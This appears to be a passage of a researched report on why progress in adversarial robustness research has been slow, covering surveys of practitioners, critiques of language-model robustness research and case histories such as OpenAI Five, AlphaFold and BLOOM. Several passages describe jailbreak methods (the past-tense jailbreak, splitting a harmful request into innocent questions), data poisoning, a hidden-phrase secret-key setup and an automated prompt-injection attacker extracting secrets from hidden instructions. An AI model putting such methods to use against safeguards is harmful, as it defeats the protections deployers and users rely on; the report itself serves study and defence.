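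The overall ratio of attacks to defences also depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. One, on attacks by people who cannot see inside a model, cited 172 attacks and 5 defences. Another, on certification, cited 19 attacks and 162 defences. With duplicates included, the overall ratio is 1.40, but it falls to 1.10 without the first review and rises to 1.92 without the second. Zhang also examined 21 other surveys, and the average ratio was 2.15 in the 15 that allowed a comparison. Attacks outnumber defences fairly consistently, but the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

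Zhang acknowledges that works cited in reviews are not a fair sample of published work. Reviews cite selectively and take time to appear, so the gap may narrow after 2022 only because recent work is missing. Much of the sample also concerns privacy and model theft, which have little to do with misleading a classifier.

Zhang considers two objections to the call for more defence research. The first is that a field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them, so a surplus of attacks may be healthy. Zhang replies that the surplus grew as the field matured, at least until 2022. This answer is reasonable for a problem as old as adversarial images, but less so for new kinds of AI agent. The second objection is that useful defences exist but organisations struggle to put them into practice. Zhang partly accepts this and thinks engineering and maintenance also deserve more reward, though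 private fixes don't give other researchers anything to build on.

Secrecy also makes companies' contribution hard to judge. Reviewers of research on model theft knew of no industry defence against several kinds of theft, and Zhang notes that companies may have undisclosed defences. A company that spends heavily on protecting its products could appear in the literature mainly as a target of other people's attacks, so publication counts are weak evidence of how much companies invest in robustness.

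### Two diagnoses of language-model research

In early 2025 two groups independently warned that robustness research on language models was about to repeat the decade of work on images. Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic and ETH Zurich, claimed in their paper's title that the field "is not making any progress". Schwinn and colleagues, most of them at universities, argued for simpler goals that researchers can measure.

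Rando and colleagues put most of the blame on the problems themselves. In image research the attacker can only alter the picture slightly. In some language-model research the attacker can also retrain the model, so a defender has to consider changes to billions of weights as well as to the input. Experiments on poisoned training data may require training a model from scratch, at a cost of millions of dollars. Researchers also commonly use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence filters answers the same way as the judge, it can score almost perfectly and still miss everything the judge misses.

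Rando and colleagues also consider whether jailbreaks could be easier to stop than adversarial images. A classifier must still recognise real cats, whereas a language model could refuse ever to explain how to build a bomb. But an attacker can split a harmful request into several innocent questions, and it is hard to say which of these the model should refuse to answer. Another objection is that researchers could have invented simple language problems but chose to work on real ones, accepting slower progress because the research would be more useful. Rando and colleagues partly agree. They want researchers to state whether a paper aims to expose a real danger or to improve scientific understanding, and their advice to study formal subproblems applies only to papers with the second aim.

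Schwinn and colleagues give a more organisational explanation, attributing much of the past decade's lack of progress to researchers who pursued better benchmark numbers without testing them rigorously. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts this kind of behaviour. Schwinn and colleagues propose breaking the problem into parts. For example, a researcher could train a model to reveal a secret key only if the user enters a particular hidden phrase. An attack succeeds if it extracts the key, so nobody has to argue about what counts as harmful. Researchers also know that a successful input exists, so if an attack fails to find one, the fault is in the attack.

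Schwinn and colleagues think universities should concentrate on this kind of controlled experiment, using openly available models, since even those with about 7 billion weights, small by current standards, remain difficult to protect. They think companies are better at scaling up promising ideas, while academics are freer to criticise, much like independent hackers who report security flaws. A company has to weigh robustness against usefulness, and a safety start-up may want to sell its own defence. Schwinn and colleagues also ask companies to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

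Simpler problems leave out important features of real chatbots. People found the past-tense jailbreak by experimenting with actual chatbots, and researchers studying secret keys might never have found it. Real products also have protections outside the language model, including safeguard classifiers that have done well in tests. A defence that looks weak alone might therefore be useful as one layer, and an attack that extracts a key might fail against the whole product.

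Research on image models gives another reason for caution. RobustBench already provides a simple objective, open models and a common test, much as Schwinn and colleagues recommend. It has made exaggerated claims easier to spot, and a four-person team could use it to see how much they had improved on earlier work. Better measurement seems necessary for research on language models, but it did not prevent progress on images from slowing after the leaderboard opened.

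### Too many papers to check

The number of new papers makes careful testing harder. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) cites a news report that NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. They put the growth at tenfold in less than ten years, much faster than the growth in qualified reviewers. ICLR's large total for 2026 suggests that the pressure extends beyond NeurIPS. Reviewers are volunteers or authors required to review because they submitted papers, and they have only a few weeks. Finding a serious flaw and proving that it matters can take much longer.

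Once a conference has accepted a flawed paper, it has few ways to correct the record. Journals can attach a correction or force a retraction, but large machine learning conferences generally leave that to the authors. Critics turn to blogs, social media or less prominent journals. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from robustness research, where a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples received about 2% as many citations as the original.

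To remedy this, they propose that the main conferences add a separate section for papers that refute or criticise earlier work. Reviewers would judge these papers on their rigour and on the importance of the claims they examine, and the original authors could respond. The conference would link each critique to the paper it concerns. NeurIPS created a similar section for datasets and benchmarks, which also had trouble gaining recognition under the ordinary reviewing rules.

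One objection is that important critiques already get into the main conferences, and some win awards. A special section could also attract petty complaints and personal attacks. Critics also make mistakes, as when the researchers who challenged one image defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues would use strict reviewing to limit these risks, but that requires more work from people already in short supply. They also acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal.

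Robustness research probably has less to gain from the proposal than most of machine learning, because its researchers have published refutations for years and built careers on them. A new section would reward more people for showing that a defence fails, but not for repairing it.

Reviewers' preference for ambitious work may also discourage small, careful tests. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that reviewers often mistake size and complexity for depth, which favours large laboratories and leaves out simple experiments that would explain why a method works. The argument is based on experience, not on a count of rejected papers. If it is right, the usual complaint that academia produces too many small papers needs qualifying, because the neglected work may be even smaller in scale than those papers.

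### Weak organisation or a hard problem

Poor organisation wasted effort. Researchers could have found the flaws in many of the defences that later failed by running standard attacks before publishing. Instead, other researchers spent time breaking these defences or building on them. A manager who required an independent attack before each publication could have prevented much of this waste.

Avoiding the waste may not have produced a robust classifier. The Lawrence Livermore study gives a rough idea of what better coordination could add. Its team planned model and data size together, which earlier groups had not done systematically, and gained about one point of robust accuracy for the same compute. Extra compute added about two more points. These gains are useful, but the best model is still about 17 points below the human estimate, and by the team's formula, closing that gap would take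 an infeasible amount of compute.

For images, then, the record points more to a hard problem than to weak organisation, but nobody has used this leaderboard to compare a large directed programme with scattered groups. The formula describes how far adversarial training can go, and a well-run programme might find a different method. Since nobody knows what that method would be, such a programme would do better to follow Arrow's advice and start with a wide variety of studies than to spend its whole budget on one enormous training run.

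Organisation probably matters more for language models, where researchers still lack an agreed test, reliable automated attacks and stable access to the leading models. No single research group can supply all three, and companies control access to the models.

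## What practitioners and researchers report in surveys and interviews

If the people who build and buy machine learning systems wanted protection from attack, companies would have a reason to let outsiders test their language models or to run their own robustness programmes. Since 2020, several teams have surveyed or interviewed these people. Most respondents had done little to protect their models, and some gave good reasons. Other teams have asked university researchers what limits their work.

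### What businesses do about attacks

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020). Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem, all of them large organisations or government bodies. Asked which attack would do the most harm, ten organisations chose poisoned training data and two chose adversarial examples.

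One security analyst worried more about phishing and malware than about attacks on models, which he or she thought looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine learning software already resisted such attacks. A customer of a machine learning service expected the supplier to deal with attacks. The sample left out start-ups, and 22 of the 28 organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, so interest among ordinary businesses was probably lower still.

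In a larger questionnaire study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, mostly approached through online communities. Only 17.2% rated the likelihood of an attack on their AI systems within a year as high or very high. About the same share had seen someone get round an AI system at work, but only five people described an attack on machine learning. Two of those five reports may not have been attacks, because they concerned driverless cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In another case, workers hired to label training data feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

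Respondents who dismissed adversarial examples mostly said that outsiders could not reach the model's inputs, that the attack did not apply to their product or that nobody had a motive to attack. Organisations that had experienced an incident or expected one had more protective measures. This fits the view that commercial pressure produces effort once failures cost money. But the measures included documentation and incident response plans, which can limit the damage from an attack without making a model harder to fool.

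Some businesses had never considered the security of their machine learning models. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) held 21 long interviews with data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. The job advertisement did not mention security, so it should not have attracted people with a special interest in it. Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks on machine learning, only one had implemented any defence, and none monitored their models for attacks.

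Mink and colleagues identified three barriers to defending machine learning models against attacks. First, employers and university courses gave practitioners little reason to learn about attacks, and the available material was mostly research papers that practitioners found hard to use. Second, practitioners could not judge how exposed their own systems were. Third, companies rarely made anyone clearly responsible for defending a model, and machine learning and security teams worked separately. The one participant whose tasks explicitly included such defences worked for a military contractor, and even there the clients often did not ask for them. The sample is too small to show how common each barrier is. Several participants worked on sales forecasts and similar tasks, where a lack of defences may do little harm.

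Better training might make people more concerned about attacks on machine learning systems. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a background in cybersecurity were more worried about attacks, but found no such link for a background in machine learning. The survey covered only 12 people, some recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023, so it is weak evidence that a machine learning background makes no difference.

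Concern does not necessarily change how companies build their products. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 and found that knowledge of AI security made no difference to how much access their organisations gave outsiders. Only 4.1% of respondents worked on a system that let outsiders both inspect the model and submit inputs, which is the access that the usual test of image classifiers assumes. By comparison, 34.6% worked on a system that gave outsiders enough access for attacks that require only submitting inputs.

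Many of those systems also limited the number of queries. Among all respondents, 15.6% allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries and about the same share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the published attacks in the comparison needed. However, almost half of the respondents adapted other people's models. An attacker who can obtain the original model can prepare an attack on it and then try that attack on the adapted version, so the 4.1% somewhat understates the danger.

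### When a robust model is not worth its price

Low demand may be a sensible response to how criminals behave. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tricks and guesswork. Someone who posts spam on Facebook cannot compute the gradients used to make most adversarial images, because the model is hidden among several other components and the poster may learn only much later, if at all, that the system has reacted. The head of AI at the security company Sophos similarly argued that computing one adversarial example is cheap, but that building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious trace is expensive, and criminals already have easier methods that work.

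The researchers included staff from Meta and two security companies, so they had seen real attacks first-hand. But the absence of reported attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies seldom find adversarial examples unless they look for them, and none of Mink and colleagues' participants monitored their models.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, set out the business case as a calculation. A robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a company has to weigh those mistakes against the attacks it would stop. If the cost of training is left out, their equation can be rearranged to give the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

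z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

Here z is the loss of accuracy, A the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the damage from a successful attack divided by the damage from an ordinary mistake. The equation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. In the table, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The first row is Raff and colleagues' own example, and the others apply the formula to more damaging attacks.

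| Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary mistake | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy | Lowest acceptable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 points | 94.05% |
| 10 times | 8.7 points | 86.3% |
| 100 times | 47.7 points | 47.3% |

The result depends just as heavily on how common attacks are. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, a company should give up no more than 0.94 points of accuracy even when each attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake.

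The formula favours robust models in one respect, because it assumes that they make no more mistakes under attack than at other times. The best CIFAR-10 classifier gets about 26% of images wrong under attack. With that failure rate, the acceptable loss in the first row falls to 0.74 points. On the other hand, Raff and colleagues may overestimate how much computation robust training would take for some companies. They say it can easily need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much as standard training, but ten-step adversarial training needs only about eleven times as much for the same model and data.

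They also argue that companies can often stop attacks more cheaply outside the model. A company can require a credit card before accepting inputs, add hand-written rules, or retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. People can also check a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate how common attacks are. In one published attack, a printed patch on a hat fooled a face-recognition system, but a guard would probably notice the hat.

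Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models in some situations, such as for antivirus software, which anyone can buy and take apart at home. In one case, researchers extracted strings of text from a product's list of trusted files and inserted them into malicious files, which the product then judged harmless. Robust models can also help after thieves have copied a company's model. Raff and colleagues rated misleading a deployed model as the most realistic of the main types of attack they considered, so they accept that the danger exists and argue only about how many businesses need robustness.

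### General-purpose models raise the stakes

The case against robust models is strongest for a model with one job. A bank can restrict who applies for a loan and write rules for suspicious applications. A general-purpose language model has to accept almost any text, often from anyone who signs up, and thousands of businesses may use the same model, so a single jailbreak could work against all of them. If the model can also send emails or make payments, a successful attack may do far more damage than an ordinary mistake, which moves the calculation towards the bottom row of the table. When a developer publishes a model's weights, every attacker gets full knowledge of the model, which few of the companies in the 2023 survey allowed.

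The practitioner surveys are a poor guide to demand for this kind of protection. Siva Kumar and colleagues did their interviews before ChatGPT existed, and Grosse and colleagues did not send their 2023 questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested applications whose hidden instructions to a language model contained secrets. An automated attacker, which adapted its strategy over hundreds of rounds, made more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in separate code, which checked the model's answers against fixed rules, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

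Language models have the weakness that worries advocates of robustness, but Raff and colleagues' advice to defend the system around the model also worked. However, most of the team worked for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences. A known secret is also unusually easy to filter, while no fixed rule can recognise every harmful answer or every payment the user did not intend.

Even if every company has judged its own risks correctly, the field may do too little research, for the reasons Nelson and Arrow gave. A filter or a sign-up requirement serves most businesses better than a robust model, so demand for robust models comes mainly from a few large developers.

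### What university researchers can train

Universities could do some of the general research that businesses have little reason to fund. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academics about the equipment they had for it. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied in April 2024, about 60% of them doctoral students. They typically had four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower, and one reported waiting up to two or three days to use them. The team advertised the survey on social media and by word of mouth, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

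Access to computing hardware varied widely. One professor's college had only a desktop computer with four chips and no shared machines, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s.

Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long it would take to train well-known models from scratch on such equipment by timing a few training steps and extrapolating. The original developers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, had used 64 GPUs for three days. Four A100s would need 41 days with default settings and 18 with the best combination of settings. Four H100s, at about $130,000, would cut this to 8 days, while two desktop chips costing about $4,000 would take 108 days.

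For a university group, skilled engineering could therefore save as much time as buying twice as many chips, but it would not be enough for every robustness project. Training an image model with 325 million weights would take an estimated 14 days on four A100s. With ten-step adversarial training, a single run would take about five months, longer than most respondents could keep the chips.

### Papers and engineering

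Researchers also say that the engineering itself hurts their careers. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 people, most of them academics, who build AI systems for charities, hospitals and public agencies. The interviews took place between March and August 2025. One participant said that a doctoral student's peers might publish three papers a year while the student spent months on engineering "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper".

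Another participant found no conference that would take a paper about fieldwork, so had to "smuggle it in" as an example in a paper about a new method. This meant adding technical improvements that "really were not that useful". One of the study's authors admitted to including trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers.

Robustness researchers who spend six months repairing a defence and attacking it again could also struggle to get academic credit, because much of that work is engineering with no new method to report. This could happen even though they do not need a hospital's cooperation and conferences already publish attacks and defences. Interviewees reported that projects also stalled because of problems at partner organisations, which changing how universities reward people would not fix.

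Reviewers' expectations differ between fields. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards that rank language models. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the highest-scoring models. One said that reviewers sometimes asked why a paper had not used a larger model, although academic budgets made that impossible. The two researchers in human–computer interaction did not report this expectation, nor did the two in systems and privacy, where reviewers look for formal guarantees.

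With so few participants, most of them students, these differences are only suggestive. Sadeghi and colleagues also conclude that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but kept using them, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. The answers about reviewers are more convincing because they concern something the participants had experienced. They suggest that reviewers in a field can judge papers without requiring a top score, which would help researchers who want to study small, formal robustness problems.

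In *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Purdue University professor Saurabh Bagchi accepts that companies have more compute, data and money. But he argues that academics can expose flaws in AI products, which company staff are often not allowed to do. Bagchi has an obvious interest in the answer, but the former OpenAI employee who described layers of internal review gave a similar account from inside industry. This freedom helps academics more with finding flaws than with repairing them. Bagchi says that they make their names by finding vulnerabilities and suggesting fixes, but that getting a fix into a product almost always requires the company's cooperation.

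Interviews like these are good evidence of what researchers believe their field rewards. Those beliefs matter even if they are partly wrong, since a student who expects reviewers to dismiss engineering will avoid it. But the interviews are much weaker evidence of what people would do under other rules. Someone who blames publication pressure might still prefer inventing new methods after getting a permanent job. Majumdar and colleagues recruited people who had published in their field despite the pressure, so the sample leaves out those who gave up and those who never wanted to do the work.

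In Aghion and colleagues' model, the case for directing research depends on how many researchers would choose the useful work if left alone, which cannot be learned from interviews. Large projects that gave researchers a single goal and rewarded them differently provide better evidence.

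## Case histories of large machine learning projects with a single goal

Four large projects each gave their participants a single goal and judged them by whether they reached it: the American military's speech-recognition programmes, OpenAI's attempt to beat professionals at the video game Dota 2, Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold, and the volunteer collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM. All four largely succeeded, so they are better evidence of how such projects operate than of how often they succeed.

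### Speech recognition and shared tests

In the 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, paid outside teams to make computers recognise speech. A DARPA programme manager, Charles Wayne, asked the standards agency NIST to create shared collections of recordings and judged the programme by how well systems recognised the speech in them, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). An early collection, TIMIT, which DARPA funded through a 1986 programme, has about five hours of speech from 630 people, each reading ten sentences.

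The usual score in this field is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaces with other words, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number the speaker said. A system that replaces four words, leaves out three and adds three in a passage of 100 words has an error rate of 10%.

A shared score gave DARPA a simple graph of progress to show sponsors and let researchers make a small change, test it and keep it if the score improved. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that teams paid for one score may neglect everything it leaves out. DARPA limited this danger by moving on to harder tasks. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013) traces progress from an artificial task with 1,000 words to reasonable accuracy on unrestricted dictation by the mid-1990s. Other tasks covered requests for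 air travel information, news broadcasts and telephone conversations, in which people hesitate, correct themselves and break off mid-word, as *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) describes.

Accuracy scores could still leave out serious weaknesses, such as slow recognition. *Speech Recognition by Composition of Weighted Finite Automata* describes a system with a 60,000-word vocabulary that had an error rate of about 10% in a 1994 test on business news. It took around 500 times as long to recognise the speech as people took to say it, so an hour of recording would take about three weeks.

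*English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2019) reported that the best systems were close to human accuracy on telephone conversations. That was more than thirty years after the TIMIT programme began, and the last part of the improvement came from deep learning. DARPA's teams refined a statistical approach that Fred Jelinek's team at IBM had laid the foundations for in the 1970s, before the programme began. DARPA contributed steady money and a fair way to compare systems. Many people credit Wayne with starting the rapid progress that followed, but computers were also getting much faster and companies had their own reasons to want speech recognition.

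RobustBench has given researchers on image robustness a similar shared test since 2020, but their progress still slowed. One reason may be that attackers adapt to each defence, whereas the recorded sentences in DARPA's speech recognition tests stayed the same whatever the recogniser did. DARPA could also tie funding to its scores, while RobustBench's maintainers cannot fund the teams they rank.

### OpenAI Five

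OpenAI wanted its system, OpenAI Five, to beat the best human professionals at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the system made about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the system learned by playing against itself and its earlier versions. The 25 people who wrote the paper were OpenAI's Dota team, so the company's managers could decide who worked on the project.

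Matches against professionals were the real test, but the team needed a measure it could use every day, so it rated each new version against a fixed set of opponents of known strength. On the TrueSkill rating scale, a player who acts at random scores 0, and a player with a lead of about 8.3 points wins roughly 80% of games.

The main training run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019, though the system was learning for only 180 days of that time. The run used about 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations, several times as many as the Lawrence Livermore team's whole study of image robustness.

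Much of the work was engineering. Every week or two the team changed the code, the model's inputs or the version of the game. By the team's rough estimate, starting again after each major change would have stretched the project from ten months to 40. The team instead built tools, which it called surgery, to carry over what the model had already learned. In the simplest case the altered model had to behave exactly like the old one:

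π̂(o) = π(o) for every observation o

π is the old model's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and π̂ is the new model's rule. The team did this more than twenty times, and changed to a new version of the game eight days before playing the world champions. It also left many design choices untested because each experiment cost so much. This was sensible for a team that had to win a match, but academic reviewers usually want to know which choices mattered.

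In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the champions, Team OG, by two games to none. The match was limited to the 17 characters the system supported, out of the 117 that players can normally choose. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, it won 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams still won at least once. This record is very good for a game-playing system but would be poor for a security system. Opening the system to thousands of strangers was therefore a more useful test of its weaknesses than the championship match.

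After the project, the team trained a second model from scratch with the final code and settings. This took two months and about a fifth of the original compute, and the new model beat the original in more than 98% of games. Most of the original compute had therefore gone into working out the code and settings. The main learning method already existed, and Berner and colleagues attribute their success to running it at a much larger scale.

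### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and determining that shape in a laboratory can be slow. DeepMind began AlphaFold in 2018 to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. Its second version dominated the 2020 round of CASP, a contest that compares predictions with unreleased laboratory results. John Moult, a biologist who co-founded CASP, said at the time that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem.

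Much of AlphaFold's foundation was academic. DeepMind trained it on protein structures that scientists had determined in laboratories and on records of amino acid sequences. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, researchers had worked on prediction since the 1970s, and Debora Marks's group at Harvard Medical School had pioneered methods that AlphaFold drew on. CASP tested predictions against answers that competitors could not see beforehand. Moult thinks DeepMind chose the problem partly because it could show clearly, even to itself, whether it had succeeded.

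DeepMind added a dedicated team, engineering and time. Demis Hassabis, who ran the company, put John Jumper in charge of the team six months after Jumper finished his doctorate, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Few universities would give a new graduate a comparable group. DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 has 34 authors and describes a final training run of about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips. A national computing centre could have provided that much computing power. The earlier experiments would have needed more, but DeepMind's main advantage was probably its ability to keep so many people on one problem.

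In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the people who wrote the original papers had moved to other work over the previous year, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Some went to projects built around Gemini, Google's language model, and others to work on enzymes, genomics or nuclear fusion. Others joined Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent. Jumper, Jonas Adler and their colleague Alexander Pritzel left for Anthropic, Jumper and Adler after moving to a team improving Google's coding models.

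Google DeepMind confirmed the moves, and a spokesperson told Scientific American that many had happened more than a year earlier. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its scientific research, said that for nine years DeepMind had organised this research around grand challenges with concrete goals, and that "the strategy has evolved". It now also builds general systems, powered by Gemini, to help scientists with many problems. The headline *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) overstates the closure, since the public can still use AlphaFold's database and prediction server.

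The break-up surprised neither Moult nor Marks. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Marks said. Outside groups have built their own versions, and Moult doubted that the break-up would slow them down. But some related problems remain unsolved, such as predicting how a protein changes shape as it works.

Commercial pressure probably contributed. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue, according to Scientific American. In August 2026 Hassabis handed over the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, whose stated priority was Gemini, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Google's chief executive and does not have the title of DeepMind CEO, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines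 and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

DeepMind dispersed the AlphaFold team only after reaching its main goal, so the case is a warning about what may happen after a project succeeds, not an example of a company giving up halfway. A company that solved robustness would need to keep some of the team to repair what attackers later broke, because releasing a defence gives attackers something new to study, whereas predicting a protein's shape does not make the protein change.

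### BLOOM

BLOOM began in late 2020 with discussions between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the organisations behind the French supercomputer Jean Zay. They wanted to train a very large language model that any researcher could study. The resulting collaboration, BigScience, lasted about a year and a half. More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from only 365 of them (*BigScience*, 2022).

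BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion weights that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that its final training took about three and a half months on 384 chips and used 1,082,990 chip-hours. That is equivalent to running 124 chips for a year, about a seventh of the largest request that the American supercomputer Frontier allowed. French research agencies granted the project computing time worth an estimated €3 million, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model*. Public computing schemes can therefore support a project of this kind.

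BigScience had a clear goal, which was to release a working model, but it had no single score like CASP's. The team chose a design by training smaller models and comparing them on two sets of language tasks. Le Scao and colleagues describe the final model's performance as competitive on a wide variety of tests, which is a vaguer standard than beating a world champion.

Most of the participants were volunteers, so nobody could assign them to tasks. They were spread over 30 working groups and made decisions by consensus. Some steps should have come one after another, such as agreeing rules for data before collecting it. But the supercomputer was available only on fixed dates, so the groups had to do much of this work at the same time. When the project needed a quick decision or was about to miss a deadline, Hugging Face often stepped in with its own staff. Two of its employees managed the programme,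 one full-time. Akiki and colleagues say it is "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much without this help.

BigScience also chose not to become a legal entity. This made it easier for company employees to join without formal permission, but the project could not pay contributors or buy licences. In a survey at the end, most suggestions for next time were for more steering, earlier entry and more funding. Almost 70% of respondents said they would join a follow-up project, but only 24 people answered, and people who had stopped taking part were probably less likely to reply.

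Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer people than took part could have trained a multilingual model. Many of the other participants worked on finding text in neglected languages, on legal questions or on an ethical charter, which were also aims of the project. A robustness project could similarly use a large group of volunteers to look for unusual attacks, but it would have more trouble getting them to repeat the same tests every month.

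### What the projects had in common

The table compares the projects. The compute figures cover only the main training runs.

| | Speech programmes | OpenAI Five | AlphaFold | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | Errors on shared recordings | Matches and a skill rating | A blind contest | Many language tasks |
| People | Many outside teams | 25 authors | 34 authors of the 2021 paper | 365 traced contributors |
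| Time | Decades, with changing tasks | 10-month main run | About two years to the 2020 result | About 18 months |
| Compute | Spread over many systems | 7 × 10²² operations | 128 cores for about 11 days | At most 6 × 10²³ operations; about €3 million |
| Who could reassign staff | The teams' employers; DARPA controlled its funding | OpenAI's managers | DeepMind's managers | Nobody, except Hugging Face for its own staff |
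| Result | Near-human accuracy on telephone speech by 2019 | Beat the world champions | "Largely solved" the problem set by CASP | A public model with 176 billion weights |

Three of the four projects had a score that outsiders trusted; the exception, BLOOM, had a product they could inspect. All four had some people whose job was to stay with the project, including BLOOM, where volunteers did much of the work. Not every project had the power to reassign staff. DARPA managed without it by controlling money and tasks, though its speech recognition work also took by far the longest of the four.

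The funders were patient in different ways. DARPA kept paying for speech research while the tasks changed, and DeepMind kept AlphaFold going after its first success. BLOOM's grant had a strict deadline, but it was large enough to cover failed experiments as well as the final run. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run produced only about 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing. A budget that covered only the last training run would have been far too small for either BLOOM or OpenAI Five.

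In most of these projects, the central idea predated the project. Speech researchers built on IBM's statistical methods, OpenAI scaled up an existing learning method, and BigScience chose a kind of model that companies had already shown to work. AlphaFold depended more on new methods but also built on academic work. This pattern fits the finding that large teams tend to develop existing ideas. It is also a reason for caution about large, goal-directed projects on robustness, where nobody yet knows which idea to develop.

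People remember these projects because they worked, and failed projects may have had the same features. An earlier directed programme in speech recognition had a clear goal and a wealthy sponsor but did not last. From 1971 to 1976 the same agency, then called ARPA, paid several teams to build systems that could understand sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. One system roughly met the target, but the agency did not fund a successor. The teams had tested their systems on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. Shared tests may be one reason the later programmes survived, although they also had much faster computers.

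Google's work on Gemini is a more recent example of a directed effort that ran into difficulty. The company had plenty of compute and could move even Nobel laureate John Jumper's team onto related work. Yet in August 2026 Axios reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, which some people at the company partly blamed on low morale. Several senior researchers, including one of Gemini's leaders, had left for competitors. The delay does not mean the model failed, and the anonymous employees may have had grievances of their own. Still, the departures, including Jumper's, recall the cost of managerial control in Aghion and colleagues' model, where researchers want extra pay if a manager can overrule them.

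### Engineers and AI agents

Around 2021, people in AI safety began to argue that a shortage of engineers was holding back their research more than a shortage of researchers. Experiments on large models needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom software. A scientist could no longer write a quick prototype and leave an engineer to tidy it up, because the prototype itself needed serious engineering. Some who made this argument were trying to hire engineers, so they had a reason to press it.

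OpenAI Five and BLOOM support the argument. OpenAI Five, which learned to play Dota 2, would have taken far longer to train without "surgery", a method for continuing training after the model or the game changed. BLOOM's training typically lost one or two chips a week to hardware failures, but it continued with little interruption because the team had spare machines and saved its progress every three hours. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the people and companies who shared their expertise the most important part of the technology. GENCI, the French agency that owns the supercomputer used for the training, lists experts from Microsoft and Nvidia among them.

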